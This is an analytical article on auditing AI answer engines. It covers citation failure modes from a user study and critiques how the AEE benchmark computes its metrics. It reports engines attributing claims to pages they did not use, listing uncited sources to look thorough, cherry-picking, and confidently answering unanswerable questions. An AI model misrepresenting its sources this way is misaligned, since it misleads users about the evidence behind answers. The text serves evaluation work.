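Every participant found citations to pages that didn't support the statement. P15 knew that one statement was true but couldn't find it in the source. P17 found that a claim about nutrients appeared nowhere in the cited article. People could discover this only by opening the page, which P4 admitted to not doing: "I'll just see that there is a source."

One cause is post-rationalization, in which the model writes a statement from memory and then attaches a page that seems to match. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) illustrates this with a question about the capital of Germany. A model that can answer from memory might cite a page that names Berlin as the capital, so the citation is correct even though the answer didn't come from that page. If it instead cites a page that merely mentions Berlin, the answer is still right but the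 citation is wrong.

Training a model to answer better doesn't seem to stop it from citing sources it didn't use. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) compared a language model with three search agents trained from it by rewarding correct answers. On questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven pointed to a source the model hadn't used. The agents did no better than the original model, and one did slightly worse.

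A reader can check whether a cited page supports a statement, though not whether the model used the page. To do this, the reader can search the page for a name or number from the statement and read the sentences around it. A matching word isn't enough, as the NASA page in Liu and colleagues' example shows. If the page doesn't support the statement, the reader can try the other listed sources. In the Elmford answer, this would lead to the council report and show that only the link was wrong.

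### Cherry-picking from a source (C.II, 19 of 21)

Participants noticed that engines took the parts of a page that suited the question and left out the rest. P8 found a source that gave both pros and cons, but the answer had used only the arguments that supported it. P7 felt "manipulated to only see one side of things."

This failure (C.II) overlaps with one-sided answers (A.II), but it concerns how an answer treats a particular source, while A.II concerns the answer as a whole. An answer can be one-sided and still represent every source fairly, if all the sources take the same side. It can also cover both sides of a debate but misrepresent a page by leaving out its main reservation.

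The model has to choose a few facts from many. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* that the standard training of these systems doesn't penalize an unbalanced choice. They built 1,907 questions about news events, each with a left-leaning, a center and a right-leaning article, and traced which facts from each article reached the answer. Models repeated slanted facts from some political sides more than others. Newer and larger models were no less biased, although the side they favored most could change from one generation to the next.

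AI summaries can also be selective on grounds other than politics. Huang and colleagues found that they gave too much weight to Wikipedia and longer pages, and too little to social media posts and negatively framed pages, even when they cited those posts and pages.

Checking the cited sentence alone won't reveal this. An auditor can read the page's headings and conclusion, look for a "however" near the passage the answer used, and ask whether the page's author would accept the answer as a fair summary. In the Elmford report, the accidents matter because they bear directly on whether to turn off the lights. Two people should judge whether the summary is fair, because readers may disagree about what it must include. Lai and colleagues' annotators, for example, agreed only moderately on which facts were slanted.

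Checking for cherry-picking is worth the trouble because no AEE metric does it. A table in Venkit and colleagues' preprint matches weaknesses to design recommendations and metrics, and of the 16 weaknesses, it omits only cherry-picking. An engine could therefore score perfectly on citation accuracy while quoting its sources very selectively.

### Missing citations (C.III, 18 of 21)

All three engines left important statements without a citation. P8 wanted a reference for a historical claim and found none. P16 disliked having to visit and compare the websites to work out where a sentence came from, when the point of using the engine was to avoid that.

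A statement without a citation may come from a retrieved page that the model failed to link, like the one about moths. Or the model may have written it from memory, in which case there might be no page to link. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) describes earlier research in which generative search engines consistently answered from the model's internal knowledge without a live web search.

A tester can distinguish a missing citation from an unsupported statement by checking every listed source for the uncited statements that matter most to the question. If a source contains the statement, the answer has a citation problem but not necessarily a factual one. If none does, the statement may still be true, but it should be treated as unsupported until the tester finds evidence elsewhere.

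It helps to check how the engine places its links before counting a citation as missing, because a link at the end of a paragraph may be meant to cover several sentences. The linked page will show whether it supports them all. Not every sentence needs a link. Liu and colleagues' strict rule makes sense for a measurement, but most readers don't need a source for common knowledge.

### Unexplained choice of sources (C.IV, 15 of 21)

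Participants couldn't tell why an engine had chosen its sources. P4 asked, "Why is it getting it from these particular sources?" P2 complained that an engine could list sources without explaining which part of the answer came from which source.

The retrieval system selects pages and the model selects among them, but the reader sees only the result, not the rejected pages or the reasons for either selection.

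Products differ a lot in which sources they cite. Huang and colleagues found that the 100 domains GPT-4o-mini with search cited most often had only a 25% overlap with the top 100 in ordinary Google results. Social media platforms made up 0.1% of GPT-4o-mini's citations, against 8.5% in AI Overviews and 13.4% of ordinary Google results. Encyclopedias and other reference works made up 27.3%, compared with about 10% in both Google products. Users can't see these differences in an answer from any one system.

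The choice of sources may also depend on what an AI system remembers about the user. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) examines this in six models and finds that stored memories might change both which sources an answer cites and how it presents them. Two people could therefore type the same question and get different evidence without knowing it.

You can't tell from a single answer why the engine chose its sources. Asking the engine to explain doesn't settle it, because the model can produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason played any part in the choice. It's more useful to check whether each cited page is the one you would have wanted. If the answer cites a news story about a study, you can look for the study itself. You can also run the same question in another engine, or in a new chat with memory off, to see whether the new answer cites an important source that the first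 one left out.

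## Spotting failures in the sources and the interface

The other eight failure modes concern the list of sources and the interface. To find them, a tester has to read the answer, compare the listed pages with one another, and try out the controls.

### Too few sources (S.I, 19 of 21)

Participants often felt that a whole answer came from one page. P16 said the engine seemed to be "pulling all of this from one source." P5 would have accepted a single source if it were "the right review paper," but the engine kept citing "one weak article throughout."

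The number of sources is a poor test, as P5's remark shows. A good review paper summarizes dozens of studies, so an answer citing only that paper may have more evidence behind it than one citing six blog posts.

The engines in the sessions cited an average of three sources per answer, and newer ones cite many more. *Synthetic Sources?*, an audit using 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, found that ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 sources per answer, Copilot 8.4, Perplexity 7.9 and Gemini 7.3. Users may not see them all. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries in December 2025 and found that Google's AI Overviews had about nine sources each but showed only three until the user clicked for more.

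An answer with many citations can still depend on one page. Grossman and colleagues collected an AI Overview that named Jake Paul the winner of his boxing match against Anthony Joshua hours before it began. The overview cited several sources, but the claim appeared in only one of them, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

A tester can check for this by opening every page cited for the answer's main claim. If only one page makes the claim, the answer has one source for it, however many pages it cites.

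### Listed sources that the answer never cites (S.II, 13 of 21)

Perplexity and Copilot listed some pages as sources but never cited them in the answer. Venkit and colleagues call this "buffing" because it makes an answer look more thorough than it is. One study participant, P5, asked why the engine had not used a listed article that seemed "much more reliable" than the ones it did use. YouChat cited every source it listed.

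This happens when the interface displays all the retrieved pages but the model uses only some of them. An extra page may still support a statement whose link is missing or wrong, but readers may assume that the model used every page listed.

The tester should open the uncited pages. Some will be irrelevant or repeat what is already in the answer. The failure is serious when a page contains evidence that would have changed the answer.

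If an engine shows no uncited pages, it may be hiding them. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025), Strauss, Yang and colleagues analyzed the search logs of about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models had a median of ten pages in the log and five citations per answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o search models seemed to cite nearly every page they read, but about 7% of their citations led to pages that weren't in the log. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI omits many uncited pages from the log.

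More recent data has the same problem. In *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026) examined responses from July 2026. They run a company that sells measurements of visibility in AI answers. In 77 Perplexity responses and 179 Gemini responses collected through the companies' APIs, the answer credited every page in the search results. ChatGPT credited 604 pages, only 5 of which were among the 1,481 in its search results.

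On these figures, S.II no longer appears in Perplexity and is nearly total in ChatGPT. Neither result shows which pages the model read, so an auditor should treat S.II as a measure of what the product displays.

### Sources of the wrong type (S.III, 12 of 20)

This is the only count out of 20, and Venkit and colleagues don't explain the missing participant. P1 objected to the engine using "a LinkedIn post when the question is a scientific one," and P2 found the sources "not convincing." Venkit and colleagues suggest that engines give blog posts and opinion pieces about as much weight as research papers and government websites.

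Sometimes the engine can't use the better source. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including Reuters, Nature and the New York Times, that appeared in both Google's ordinary results and its AI Overviews but never in Gemini's citations. All 21 block Google-Extended, the crawler setting that lets a website keep its pages out of Gemini's answers.

The effect on quality is hard to measure. For questions about US politicians, Grossman and colleagues looked up the sources in a database of media credibility ratings. Sites with medium or low ratings made up 15.0% of Gemini's sources, 11.4% of those in AI Overviews and 10.6% of ordinary Google results. The database covers only about half of the sources, so the small gap between AI Overviews and ordinary search is weak evidence of a difference in quality.

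A newer worry is that engines cite pages written by AI. *Synthetic Sources?* ran the cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, and it flagged about 16% of them. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The true shares could be higher, because Pangram missed about 31% of 105 articles from sites known for publishing AI text. An AI-written page can be accurate, but readers usually can't tell they're reading one. None of the 200 flagged pages that the study checked by hand disclosed the use of AI.

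A tester can ask who wrote each source behind an important claim, when they wrote it, and how they would know. The right type of source depends on the question. A LinkedIn post is poor evidence about a drug's side effects, but a forum thread may be the best evidence about whether a phone case turns yellow after a year.

### One text under several numbers (S.IV, 12 of 21)

P3 noticed that sources 1 and 2 were "the same content in different formats." P9 found one website that the engine was "citing differently multiple times" and regretted not checking the earlier answers for the same thing.

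Venkit and colleagues illustrate this with a screenshot in which Perplexity retrieved eight sources, many of them duplicates. The answer cites the duplicates under different numbers, so a reader who doesn't open them would think several sources agree.

Websites often republish each other's articles, and a search engine can return each copy as a separate result. AI search tools in a Columbia University study cited syndicated and copied versions of news articles, according to Fortune (2025).

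Suppose an engine finds eight pages about the street lights in Elmford, the invented town from the earlier example. One is a council press release, four are news sites' reprints of it, and one is a blog post that quotes it. The other two are a residents' survey and the electricity company's figures. The list has eight links but only three independent origins, and an error in the press release would probably appear on six pages.

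Copies of a source add almost no evidence. If each of three independent sources has a 10% chance of getting a fact wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the three are copies of one text, the chance is still 10%.

Searching for a distinctive sentence in quotation marks will usually find copies. Paraphrases are harder to spot, so the tester should also trace important figures to where they first appeared, then count the original sources instead of the links.

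### No way to choose the sources (U.I, 17 of 21)

An answer engine selects its sources before the user sees anything, whereas Google lets the user choose from a page of results. Participant P11 complained of the sources, "I cannot choose or remove the ones it chose," and P5 trusted their own judgment of sources more than the engine's selection.

Google also narrows the choice. Grossman and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 97% of clicks in ordinary search go to the first page of results. The choice participants missed was therefore mostly among the links on that page, which is still more choice than an answer engine gave them.

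The obvious test is to tell the engine to leave out a particular website and check whether it still cites that site. One run isn't enough, because the sources vary between runs anyway. When Mehri and colleagues sent Google the same query twice on the same day, only about two thirds of the pages cited in one AI Overview appeared in the other.

A few runs can also mislead. If a site doesn't appear in any of k runs, the 95% upper limit on p, its chance of appearing in each run, comes from (1 − p)^k = 0.05. For three runs, the limit is 63%, so a site that usually appears could be missing from all three by luck. Bringing the limit below 10% takes 29 runs. The test needs fewer runs if it uses a site that the engine cites almost every time without the instruction. If that site then disappears from several runs in a row with the instruction, the instruction probably worked.

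### Answering without asking what the user meant (U.II, 17 of 21)

The complaints that Venkit and colleagues classify as a lack of human input are mostly about lost context. Participant P7 thought "the sources were right, but the context is lost." Participants wanted the engine to ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous. The engines were built around a single exchange, so they guessed the most likely meaning and answered that.

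A tester can ask a question that depends on a missing fact, such as "When is the tax deadline?" without naming a country. The engine passes if it asks which country, states its assumption, or gives the dates for several countries. It fails if it gives one country's date without mentioning that others differ. Stating the assumption is often better than asking a clarifying question, which adds a step for the user.

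Twelve of the 21 participants noticed that the engines assumed the user was asking about a Western country, usually the United States. When P9 asked a general question, the second sentence of the answer was about the US government, "which I didn't specify." P8 complained that answers about agriculture ignored differences between countries such as India. Venkit and colleagues put this in an appendix of minor findings, although as many participants raised it as complained about duplicate content.

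They attribute it to a Western slant in the models and in the sources the models select. But engines often use the searcher's location, and the paper doesn't report where participants were. If P9 was in the United States, it would be reasonable to assume the question was about that country, though the answer should have stated the assumption. Running the same question from two countries would help distinguish between these explanations.

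The tester should also check accuracy across languages. In Stanford HAI's audit of six chatbots on current news, even the five strongest had an error rate of about 16% in Hindi, compared with 5% to 8% in the other regions tested.

### Answering when there is no answer (10 of 21)

The second minor finding is that engines produce an answer even when the information doesn't exist. P7 asked about a combination of three topics that no paper had studied together, "but it still generates an answer." P12 said an engine had taken terms from random parts of a paper and built sentences that didn't address the question.

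A search nearly always returns something, and the model is instructed to write an answer from it. In the Stanford HAI audit, 32.7% of the errors came from using a source on a related topic that had different facts. Columbia Journalism Review reports that in the Columbia study, eight AI search tools gave wrong answers, often confidently, to more than 60% of queries asking them to identify news articles. The boxing result was also a forced answer, since nobody had won yet.

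Venkit and colleagues suggest testing with the question "Does the theorem of Law dispersion explain relative accentuation?" No such theorem exists, and a good engine would point that out. A question like P7's is harder because each topic is real and the search will find plenty of pages. A good answer to it would state that no source covers the combination, and could then offer the nearest evidence, labeled as such. The tester should also include similar questions that do have answers, because otherwise an engine that refuses every question would pass.

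### Extra work to verify (U.III, 14 of 21)

Participant P2 said that even "five paragraphs with 300 sources" wouldn't help, because each source would still need checking. Participant P5 said the engine "does not speed up the process." A citation usually opens a whole page, so the user has to read the summary and then search the page for the cited passage.

This complaint conflicts with the one about too few sources. ChatGPT's average of nearly 15 sources per answer would satisfy people who want more evidence but give careful readers more to check. Links that open the relevant passage would ease the conflict better than changing the number of sources.

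Venkit and colleagues don't report separate times for the answer engines and Google, so the extra work is only the participants' impression. It also depends on the user, since someone who accepts the answer without checking saves time. Participants clicked on only about one source per answer, so some of them may have been describing work they felt they should do.

A test could time how long people take to find the answer to a factual question and confirm it on a source page. Each person would use the answer engine for some questions and ordinary search for others, so that seeing an answer with one tool doesn't help them find it faster with the other.

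### Unfamiliar citation formats (U.IV, 12 of 21)

Bracketed citation numbers are familiar to academics but not to everyone. P10, a program manager, didn't understand them "because in my job and daily life, it isn't used." P14 thought that "my mom or aunt" wouldn't know what to make of them. Most participants were researchers, so the study has little direct evidence about people who never use citations at work.

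Copilot displayed the source when the user hovered over a sentence, and Venkit and colleagues report that people who used it understood better where the information came from. Hovering isn't possible on most phones, so a tester should try the mobile version too. One test is to show an answer to someone outside academia, point to a sentence, and, without explaining the citation numbers, ask them to find the page it came from.

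The quote praising Copilot's hover feature comes from P2, who is listed under Perplexity but may have known Copilot from elsewhere.

A clearer sign of mislabeling is that P16, listed under YouChat, and P17, listed under Copilot, both describe comparing notes with a website as "an additional step which no one wants to do." The surrounding sentences are almost identical too, so one person's remark may appear under two names. The remark supports two different failure modes, missing citations and extra work.

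P12's quote about unused sources may be correctly listed under YouChat. P12 was describing a cited page with "a blurb citing to the other source," so both depended on the same original. That fits duplicate content better than unused sources, and it could have happened on YouChat.

Because of these mismatches, a quote isn't good evidence that a particular engine had a particular problem, though the problems may still have been real.

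### From complaints to social harms

Venkit and colleagues argue that answer engines also cause wider social harms, starting with a loss of choice. In their study, the engines listed few sources, and participants complained that they couldn't change them. But participants could still use Google and often went back to it for more detail. The argument is stronger when an AI answer appears by default. Grossman and colleagues found that Google showed an AI Overview above the ordinary results for 51.5% of a representative set of real queries. Users who know to add "-AI" to the query can avoid it.

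Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews and Gemini put popular websites first less often than ordinary Google search does, contrary to the related claim that answer engines favor popular results and push aside less visible sources. The first source came from one of the 1,000 most popular sites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary Google search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. This doesn't settle whether minority views lose out, because a small website can still repeat a majority opinion.

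The case that answer engines hurt publishers starts with how few links participants clicked in the sessions. One participant, P9, predicted that websites would lose advertising revenue because people would stop visiting them. Venkit and colleagues also saw Perplexity retrieve content from subscription sites, so users could read the information without hitting the paywall. They didn't measure any publisher's traffic or income.

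Later evidence supports the concern about traffic. In the experiment that hid AI Overviews from some Google users, those who saw them clicked through to fewer outside websites. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) also argues that direct answers make the original sources less visible and less visited.

Publishers benefit from citations only if answers cite them. Strauss and colleagues estimate that a typical answer from Gemini or Sonar in early 2025 left about three relevant pages uncited. When an answer links to a copied article, it sends readers to the wrong publisher. A publisher that blocks an answer engine's crawler protects its content but loses citations, and the answers lose a good source. Some smaller websites may benefit, since AI Overviews and Gemini cite them more often than ordinary search lists them.

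The claim about checking habits has the least support. Venkit and colleagues saw participants check few sources, especially when a question matched their opinions. They argue that regular use could erode critical thinking. P2 expected to stop checking sources eventually. P4 worried that younger people would "blindly trust" the answers, but had also admitted to not verifying citations.

A single 90-minute session can't test these predictions because it can't show whether a habit is changing. Testing them would require following people for months, randomly assigning some to avoid answer engines, and measuring how often each group checks a claim at the start and end.

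## Computing the eight metrics from an answer

The checks so far require a person to open and read the pages for one answer at a time. Venkit and colleagues automated part of this work in AEE to score 909 answers from the three engines. Scripts collect each answer and its sources, and an LLM judge (a language model used in place of a human annotator) labels them. Most of the metrics are then simple counts.

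### Collecting an answer and labeling its statements

AEE needs the query, the answer text, the citations in it and the web address of every listed source. The engines' APIs, which let other programs send queries, didn't supply all four, so the team wrote scripts that open each engine's website in a browser and copy what appears there. Every new engine needs its own script because each site arranges its pages differently.

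The judge, by default OpenAI's GPT-4o, then splits the answer into statements. Venkit and colleagues define a statement as a sentence or, occasionally, part of one, but in their published prompt they ask for whole sentences, copied exactly. A sentence that makes two claims, such as "Zoos breed endangered animals and cost cities nothing", would therefore get a single verdict, even if a source supports only the first claim.

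In the same step, the judge marks each sentence as a core statement or as filler, such as "That's a great question!" Under the prompt, anything related to the answer counts as core, so even a vague sentence counts if it's on topic. The judge should also expect a sentence with a citation to almost always be core.

For debate queries, the judge also labels each statement pro, con or neutral. The label depends on how the query is worded. For the benchmark query "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", a statement that solar power can meet a country's needs would be con. It would be pro if the query asked why alternative energy can replace fossil fuels.

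The judge also rates the whole answer's confidence from 1 (strongly not confident) to 5 (strongly confident). According to the preprint, the prompt includes example phrases for each level, but the prompt it prints has none. That prompt describes level 5 as language that is "very clear and confident," so an answer might get a 5 partly for being clearly written. The judge doesn't receive the sources at this step either, so it can rate how confident the answer sounds but not whether the evidence justifies that confidence.

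### Building the two matrices

Next, AEE fetches the text of each listed page with Reader, a tool from Jina.ai. The team inspected about 100 of the extracted texts and found them satisfactory, apart from stray menu items and ads. Reader returned an error for about 15% of the addresses because the page was unavailable or behind a paywall. AEE leaves these sources out of every calculation that needs the page's text.

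The results go into two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source:

- **The citation matrix (C)** has a 1 where the statement cites the source and a 0 everywhere else. A script can fill it in from the links in the answer.
- **The factual support matrix (F)** has a 1 where the page's content supports the statement, whether or not the answer cites the page there.

For each cell of the support matrix, the judge receives one statement and the full text of one page, and rates the page's support for the statement as full, partial or none. But a cell can only be 0 or 1, and Venkit and colleagues don't explain how they score "partial." Anyone repeating the audit has to choose a rule and report it. Counting partial support as 1 rather than 0 can only raise Citation Accuracy and lower Unsupported Statements, so two teams using different rules could get different scores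 from the same answers.

Checking each page separately also means that two pages can't support a statement together. AEE has no equivalent of Liu and colleagues' rule for combined sources. When a sentence makes two claims and cites one page for each, AEE counts both citations as wrong and the sentence as unsupported if it scores partial support as 0.

The number of judgments is the number of statements times the number of sources, so long reports take a lot of work to check. Venkit and colleagues put the total for the preprint at around 80,000. *DeepTRACE* gives the same figure, which seems to have been carried over from the earlier paper. The average report from GPT-5's deep research mode had 141.6 statements and 18.3 sources, or about 2,600 pairs to check. At that rate, the benchmark's 303 queries would take nearly 800,000 judgments for this one system.

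### An example with seven statements and five sources

Venkit and colleagues illustrate the metrics with an invented answer to a debate query. Three of its seven statements are pro, two are con and two are neutral. The last statement is filler, and the answer has a confidence score of 4.

The paper gives all seven citations but only some of the support, so the support in this table is a reconstruction. It is consistent with every detail and result given there, but other arrangements would be too.

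| Statement | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cited, supports | – | – | Supports | – |
| 2 | – | Cited, supports | Supports | – | Supports |
| 3 | Cited | – | Cited | – | – |
| 4 | – | Cited, supports | – | – | – |
| 5 | – | Supports | Supports | – | Cited, supports |
| 6 | – | – | Supports | Cited | – |
| 7 (filler) | – | – | – | – | – |

These are the eight metrics and their values for this answer. The definition of Uncited Sources corrects an error in the printed one.

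| Metric | Definition | Value | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-Sided Answer | 0 if the answer has both pro and con statements, otherwise 1 | 0 | Low |
| Overconfident Answer | 1 if One-Sided Answer is 1 and confidence is 5, otherwise 0 | 0 | Low |
| Relevant Statements | Relevant statements / all statements | 6/7 | High |
| Uncited Sources | Listed sources that the answer never cites / listed sources | 0/5 | Low |
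| Unsupported Statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports / relevant statements | 1/6 | Low |
| Source Necessity | Fewest sources that together support every supported statement / listed sources | 3/5 | High |
| Citation Accuracy | Citations to a source that supports the statement / all citations | 4/7 | High |
| Citation Thoroughness | Citations to a source that supports the statement / all pairs of a statement and a source that supports it | 4/10 | High |

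### The answer text metrics

**One-Sided Answer** applies only to debate queries. The example passes because it has statements on both sides, and it would still pass with five pro statements and one con. The formula gives a 1 to any answer that doesn't have both sides, so an answer with only neutral statements fails. An answer that argues only against the query's slant also fails, even though that is the opposite of sycophancy. A high rate of one-sided answers therefore doesn't prove that an engine agrees with its users. An auditor should keep the counts of pro and con statements, which show which way each answer leans and by how much.

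**Overconfident Answer** also applies only to debate queries. Venkit and colleagues combined confidence with one-sidedness because it's hard to decide how confident an answer to a given query should be, and participants disliked answers that were both very sure and one-sided. This approach is reasonable, but it misses a lot of overconfidence. A balanced answer that overstates every claim passes, and an answer to an expertise query can never count as overconfident. An engine's overconfidence rate also can't exceed its rate of one-sided answers.

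**Relevant Statements** is 6/7 in the example because only the last statement is filler. The metric measures how much of the answer is padding, but a high score doesn't mean the answer deals well with the question, since the judge accepts any sentence that is on topic.

### The source metrics

**Uncited Sources** has a mistake in its printed definition. Venkit and colleagues define it as the number of cited sources divided by the number of listed sources, which is the share the answer cites. In the example, the answer cites all five sources, so the printed formula gives 5/5, but they report 0/5, the share it doesn't cite. *DeepTRACE* has the same mistake.

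The published scores must use the uncited share, because YouChat, which cited every source it listed in the user study, scored 1.1%. Someone who programmed the formula as printed would rate the engines that cite all their sources as the worst.

**Unsupported Statements** excludes filler, which leaves six statements to check in the example. A statement counts as supported if any listed source supports it, even if the answer cites a different one. Statement 6 cites source 4, which doesn't support it, but it counts as supported because source 3 does. Only statement 3 has no supporting source.

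For **Source Necessity**, sources 2 and 3 must both be included, because only source 2 supports statement 4 and only source 3 supports statement 6. Between them they also support statements 2 and 5. That leaves statement 1, which needs source 1 or source 4, so three sources are enough and the score is 3/5.

The name is slightly misleading because the metric counts the fewest sources that would suffice. Sources 1 and 4 can replace each other, so only sources 2 and 3 are necessary in the ordinary sense.

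### The citation metrics

The two citation metrics compare the matrices cell by cell:

Citation Accuracy = Σ(C × F) / ΣC

Citation Thoroughness = Σ(C × F) / ΣF

C × F multiplies each cell of the citation matrix by the same cell of the support matrix, so the product is 1 only where the answer cites a source that supports the statement. Σ adds up all the cells. In the example, the sum of C × F is 4, with one supporting citation each for statements 1, 2, 4 and 5. Dividing by the seven citations gives 4/7, and dividing by the ten pairs where a source supports a statement gives 4/10.

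**Citation Accuracy** is close to the citation precision that Liu and colleagues measured. AEE has no equivalent of their citation recall, the share of statements that their own citations fully support. Citation recall in the example would be 4/6 if every 1 in the support matrix means full support, because statement 3 has no support and statement 6 has the wrong citation. It would be useful to add because it measures how often a reader who follows the links will find the evidence, and it can be computed from the two existing matrices without extra judgments.

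**Citation Thoroughness** is higher when an engine cites more of the sources that support each statement. If the example had exactly one correct citation for each of its five supported statements, most readers would be satisfied and Citation Accuracy would be 100%, but Citation Thoroughness would be only 5/10.

Duplicates make this worse. In the earlier example of the Elmford street lights, a press release, four reprints and a blog post all contain the same claim. An answer that cites only the press release for that claim scores 1/6, while one that cites all six pages scores 6/6. Source Necessity instead penalizes the engine for listing the copies. A low thoroughness score might therefore mean that the engine left out useful citations, or only that it didn't cite every copy.

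### Empty answers, averages and missing pages

Some answers have no citations, which makes their Citation Accuracy 0/0. Venkit and colleagues give no rule for this case. Scoring these answers as 0 lowers the engine's score for missing citations, when the metric should measure wrong ones. Excluding these answers seems better, as long as the auditor reports how many there were.

The overall score also depends on how the answers are combined. Suppose one answer has a single citation, which is correct, and another has nine, of which three are correct. Averaging the two scores gives 67%, but pooling the citations gives 4/10, or 40%. The preprint describes most metrics as computed on all 909 samples, which suggests averaging over answers, but it doesn't specify the method for the ratios.

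The pages that Reader can't open also affect the scores. In the example, suppose source 2 is behind a paywall and AEE drops it:

| Metric | All five pages load | Source 2 doesn't load |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported Statements | 1/6 (17%) | 2/6 (33%) |
| Source Necessity | 3/5 (60%) | 2/4 (50%) |
| Citation Accuracy | 4/7 (57%) | 2/5 (40%) |
| Citation Thoroughness | 4/10 (40%) | 2/7 (29%) |

The answer is the same, but all four scores are worse. Statement 4 now counts as unsupported because its only source is gone. Venkit and colleagues leave these pages out because, they argue, a user probably couldn't open them either. That is fair for a page that no longer exists, but less convincing for a paywalled page, which a subscriber can read. An auditor should at least report how many statements cite a page that didn't load, since those statements are unverified rather than unsupported.

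### Source Necessity names the wrong problem

Finding the fewest sources that support every supported statement is a standard computer science problem called set cover. Venkit and colleagues describe it as minimum vertex cover, a different problem that can have a different answer, and name the Hopcroft-Karp algorithm as their method. *DeepTRACE* repeats both the description and the method.

To see why, we can draw a dot for each statement and each source, and a line wherever a source supports a statement. A set cover is a group of sources such that every supported statement has a line to at least one of them. A vertex cover is a group of dots that includes at least one end of every line, and it can contain statements as well as sources.

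Suppose sources A and B both support the same two statements. Either source alone covers both statements, so the smallest set cover has size one. But there are four lines and each dot touches only two of them, so a vertex cover needs two dots, either both sources or both statements.

The Hopcroft-Karp algorithm finds a maximum matching, the largest possible set of statement-source pairs in which no statement or source appears twice, so it doesn't solve set cover either. When all the lines run between two separate groups of dots, as they do here, this matching is the same size as the smallest vertex cover. NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs, has a function that turns the matching into the cover. With sources A and B, the function returns both statements or both sources, depending on which group the programmer lists first. A program that counted the sources in the cover would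 therefore report zero or two necessary sources, when the correct number is one.

Venkit and colleagues give sources 1, 2 and 3 as a minimum vertex cover for their example, but these sources form a set cover, not a vertex cover. A vertex cover would have to include source 5 or statement 2, because source 5 supports statement 2. The example therefore shows that they meant to measure a set cover.

In the reconstructed matrix, the smallest vertex cover is statement 1 plus sources 2, 3 and 5. It happens to contain three sources, so a program that counted them would print the expected 3/5. But those three sources don't support statement 1. The example therefore can't show whether a program is right, while the case of sources A and B can:

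| What the program counts | Worked example | Sources A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Sources in the smallest set cover (correct) | 3/5 | 1/2 |
| Sources in the smallest vertex cover | 3/5 | 0/2 or 2/2 |
| All dots in the smallest vertex cover | 4/5 | 2/2 |
| Sources in a vertex cover made only of sources | 5/5 | 2/2 |

The difference could be large in practice, because real answers usually have many more statements than sources. For example, an answer might have ten statements and four listed sources, all copies of one press release that supports every statement. One source would be enough, so Source Necessity should be 1/4. Any of the vertex cover calculations gives 4/4, a perfect score, even though the metric is supposed to catch duplicate sources.

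Calculating the metric correctly is easy for a short source list. With five sources there are only 31 possible groups, so a program can try them all, starting with the smallest. That won't work for long reports. YouChat's deep research mode listed 57.2 sources on average, and 57 sources have more than 100 quadrillion possible groups. For these, an auditor can give the problem to an integer programming solver, in this form:

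Minimize Σⱼ xⱼ, subject to Σⱼ Fᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ 1 for every supported statement i

Here xⱼ is 1 if source j is in the group and 0 if it isn't, and Fᵢⱼ is the cell of the support matrix for statement i and source j. The condition requires each supported statement to have at least one of its supporting sources in the group.

The shortcut of repeatedly picking the source that supports the most remaining statements can select more sources than necessary. Suppose one source supports statements 1, 2 and 3, another supports 4, 5 and 6, and a third supports 1, 2, 4 and 5. The shortcut picks the third source first because it supports four statements, and then needs both of the others to cover 3 and 6, even though the first two sources alone cover all six statements.

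### What the released code settles

Salesforce AI Research put its code on GitHub in the repository SalesforceAIResearch/answer-engine-eval. The front page, *Answer Engine (RAG) Evaluation*, offers the code and data needed to reproduce the experiments but doesn't explain how any metric is calculated. The scores show that the mistake in Uncited Sources is only in the printed definition. It remains unclear whether the published Source Necessity percentages come from set cover or from one of the vertex cover calculations.

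Anyone who reuses the code should first test it on the case of sources A and B. If the result isn't 1/2, they should replace the Source Necessity calculation and not compare their scores for that metric with the published ones. The other seven metrics don't depend on this calculation.

### Which failure modes the metrics cover

In their table of design recommendations, Venkit and colleagues link nine of the 16 failure modes to a metric and leave the other seven without one. Eight metrics cover the nine failure modes because Source Necessity is linked to two of them.

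| Failure mode | Metric | What the metric misses |
|---|---|---|
| A.I Too little detail | None | Missing figures, dates and conditions |
| A.II One-sided answers | One-Sided Answer | How much space and evidence each side gets |
| A.III Overconfident language | Overconfident Answer | Expertise queries, and claims that go further than their source |
| A.IV Simplistic writing | Relevant Statements | Whether the answer analyzes anything |
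| C.I Misattribution | Citation Accuracy | Pages that didn't load |
| C.II Cherry-picking | None | Reservations that the answer leaves out |
| C.III Missing citations | Unsupported Statements | Uncited statements that a listed source supports |
| C.IV Unexplained choice of sources | Source Necessity | Why the engine chose a source |
| S.I Too few sources | None | Answers that depend on one page |
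| S.II Listed sources never cited | Uncited Sources | Retrieved pages that the interface hides |
| S.III Sources of the wrong type | Citation Thoroughness | Who wrote the page and whether they are reliable |
| S.IV Duplicate content | Source Necessity | Whether two pages have the same origin |
| U.I to U.IV Interface problems | None | Everything about using the product |

Venkit and colleagues left out the interface because the answer, citations and source text don't show how it works. Testing it would require human testers or software that can interpret screenshots.

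The metrics match well for misattribution and for listed sources that the answer never cites. Several other matches are weak, and the one for missing citations is one of the most confusing. In the short Elmford answer from earlier, the charity's page supports the uncited statement about moths, so Unsupported Statements is 0/3, a perfect score on the metric meant for missing citations, even though the answer is missing one. Citation Thoroughness is 1/3, partly because of the missing citation and partly because the statement about the lighting bill cites the wrong page. An auditor can measure missing citations directly by counting the relevant statements whose row in the citation matrix is empty, which is one of three in this answer.

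The metrics don't detect cherry-picking because the support prompt tests only whether the page backs the sentence, not whether the answer leaves out something else on the page that the reader needs to know.

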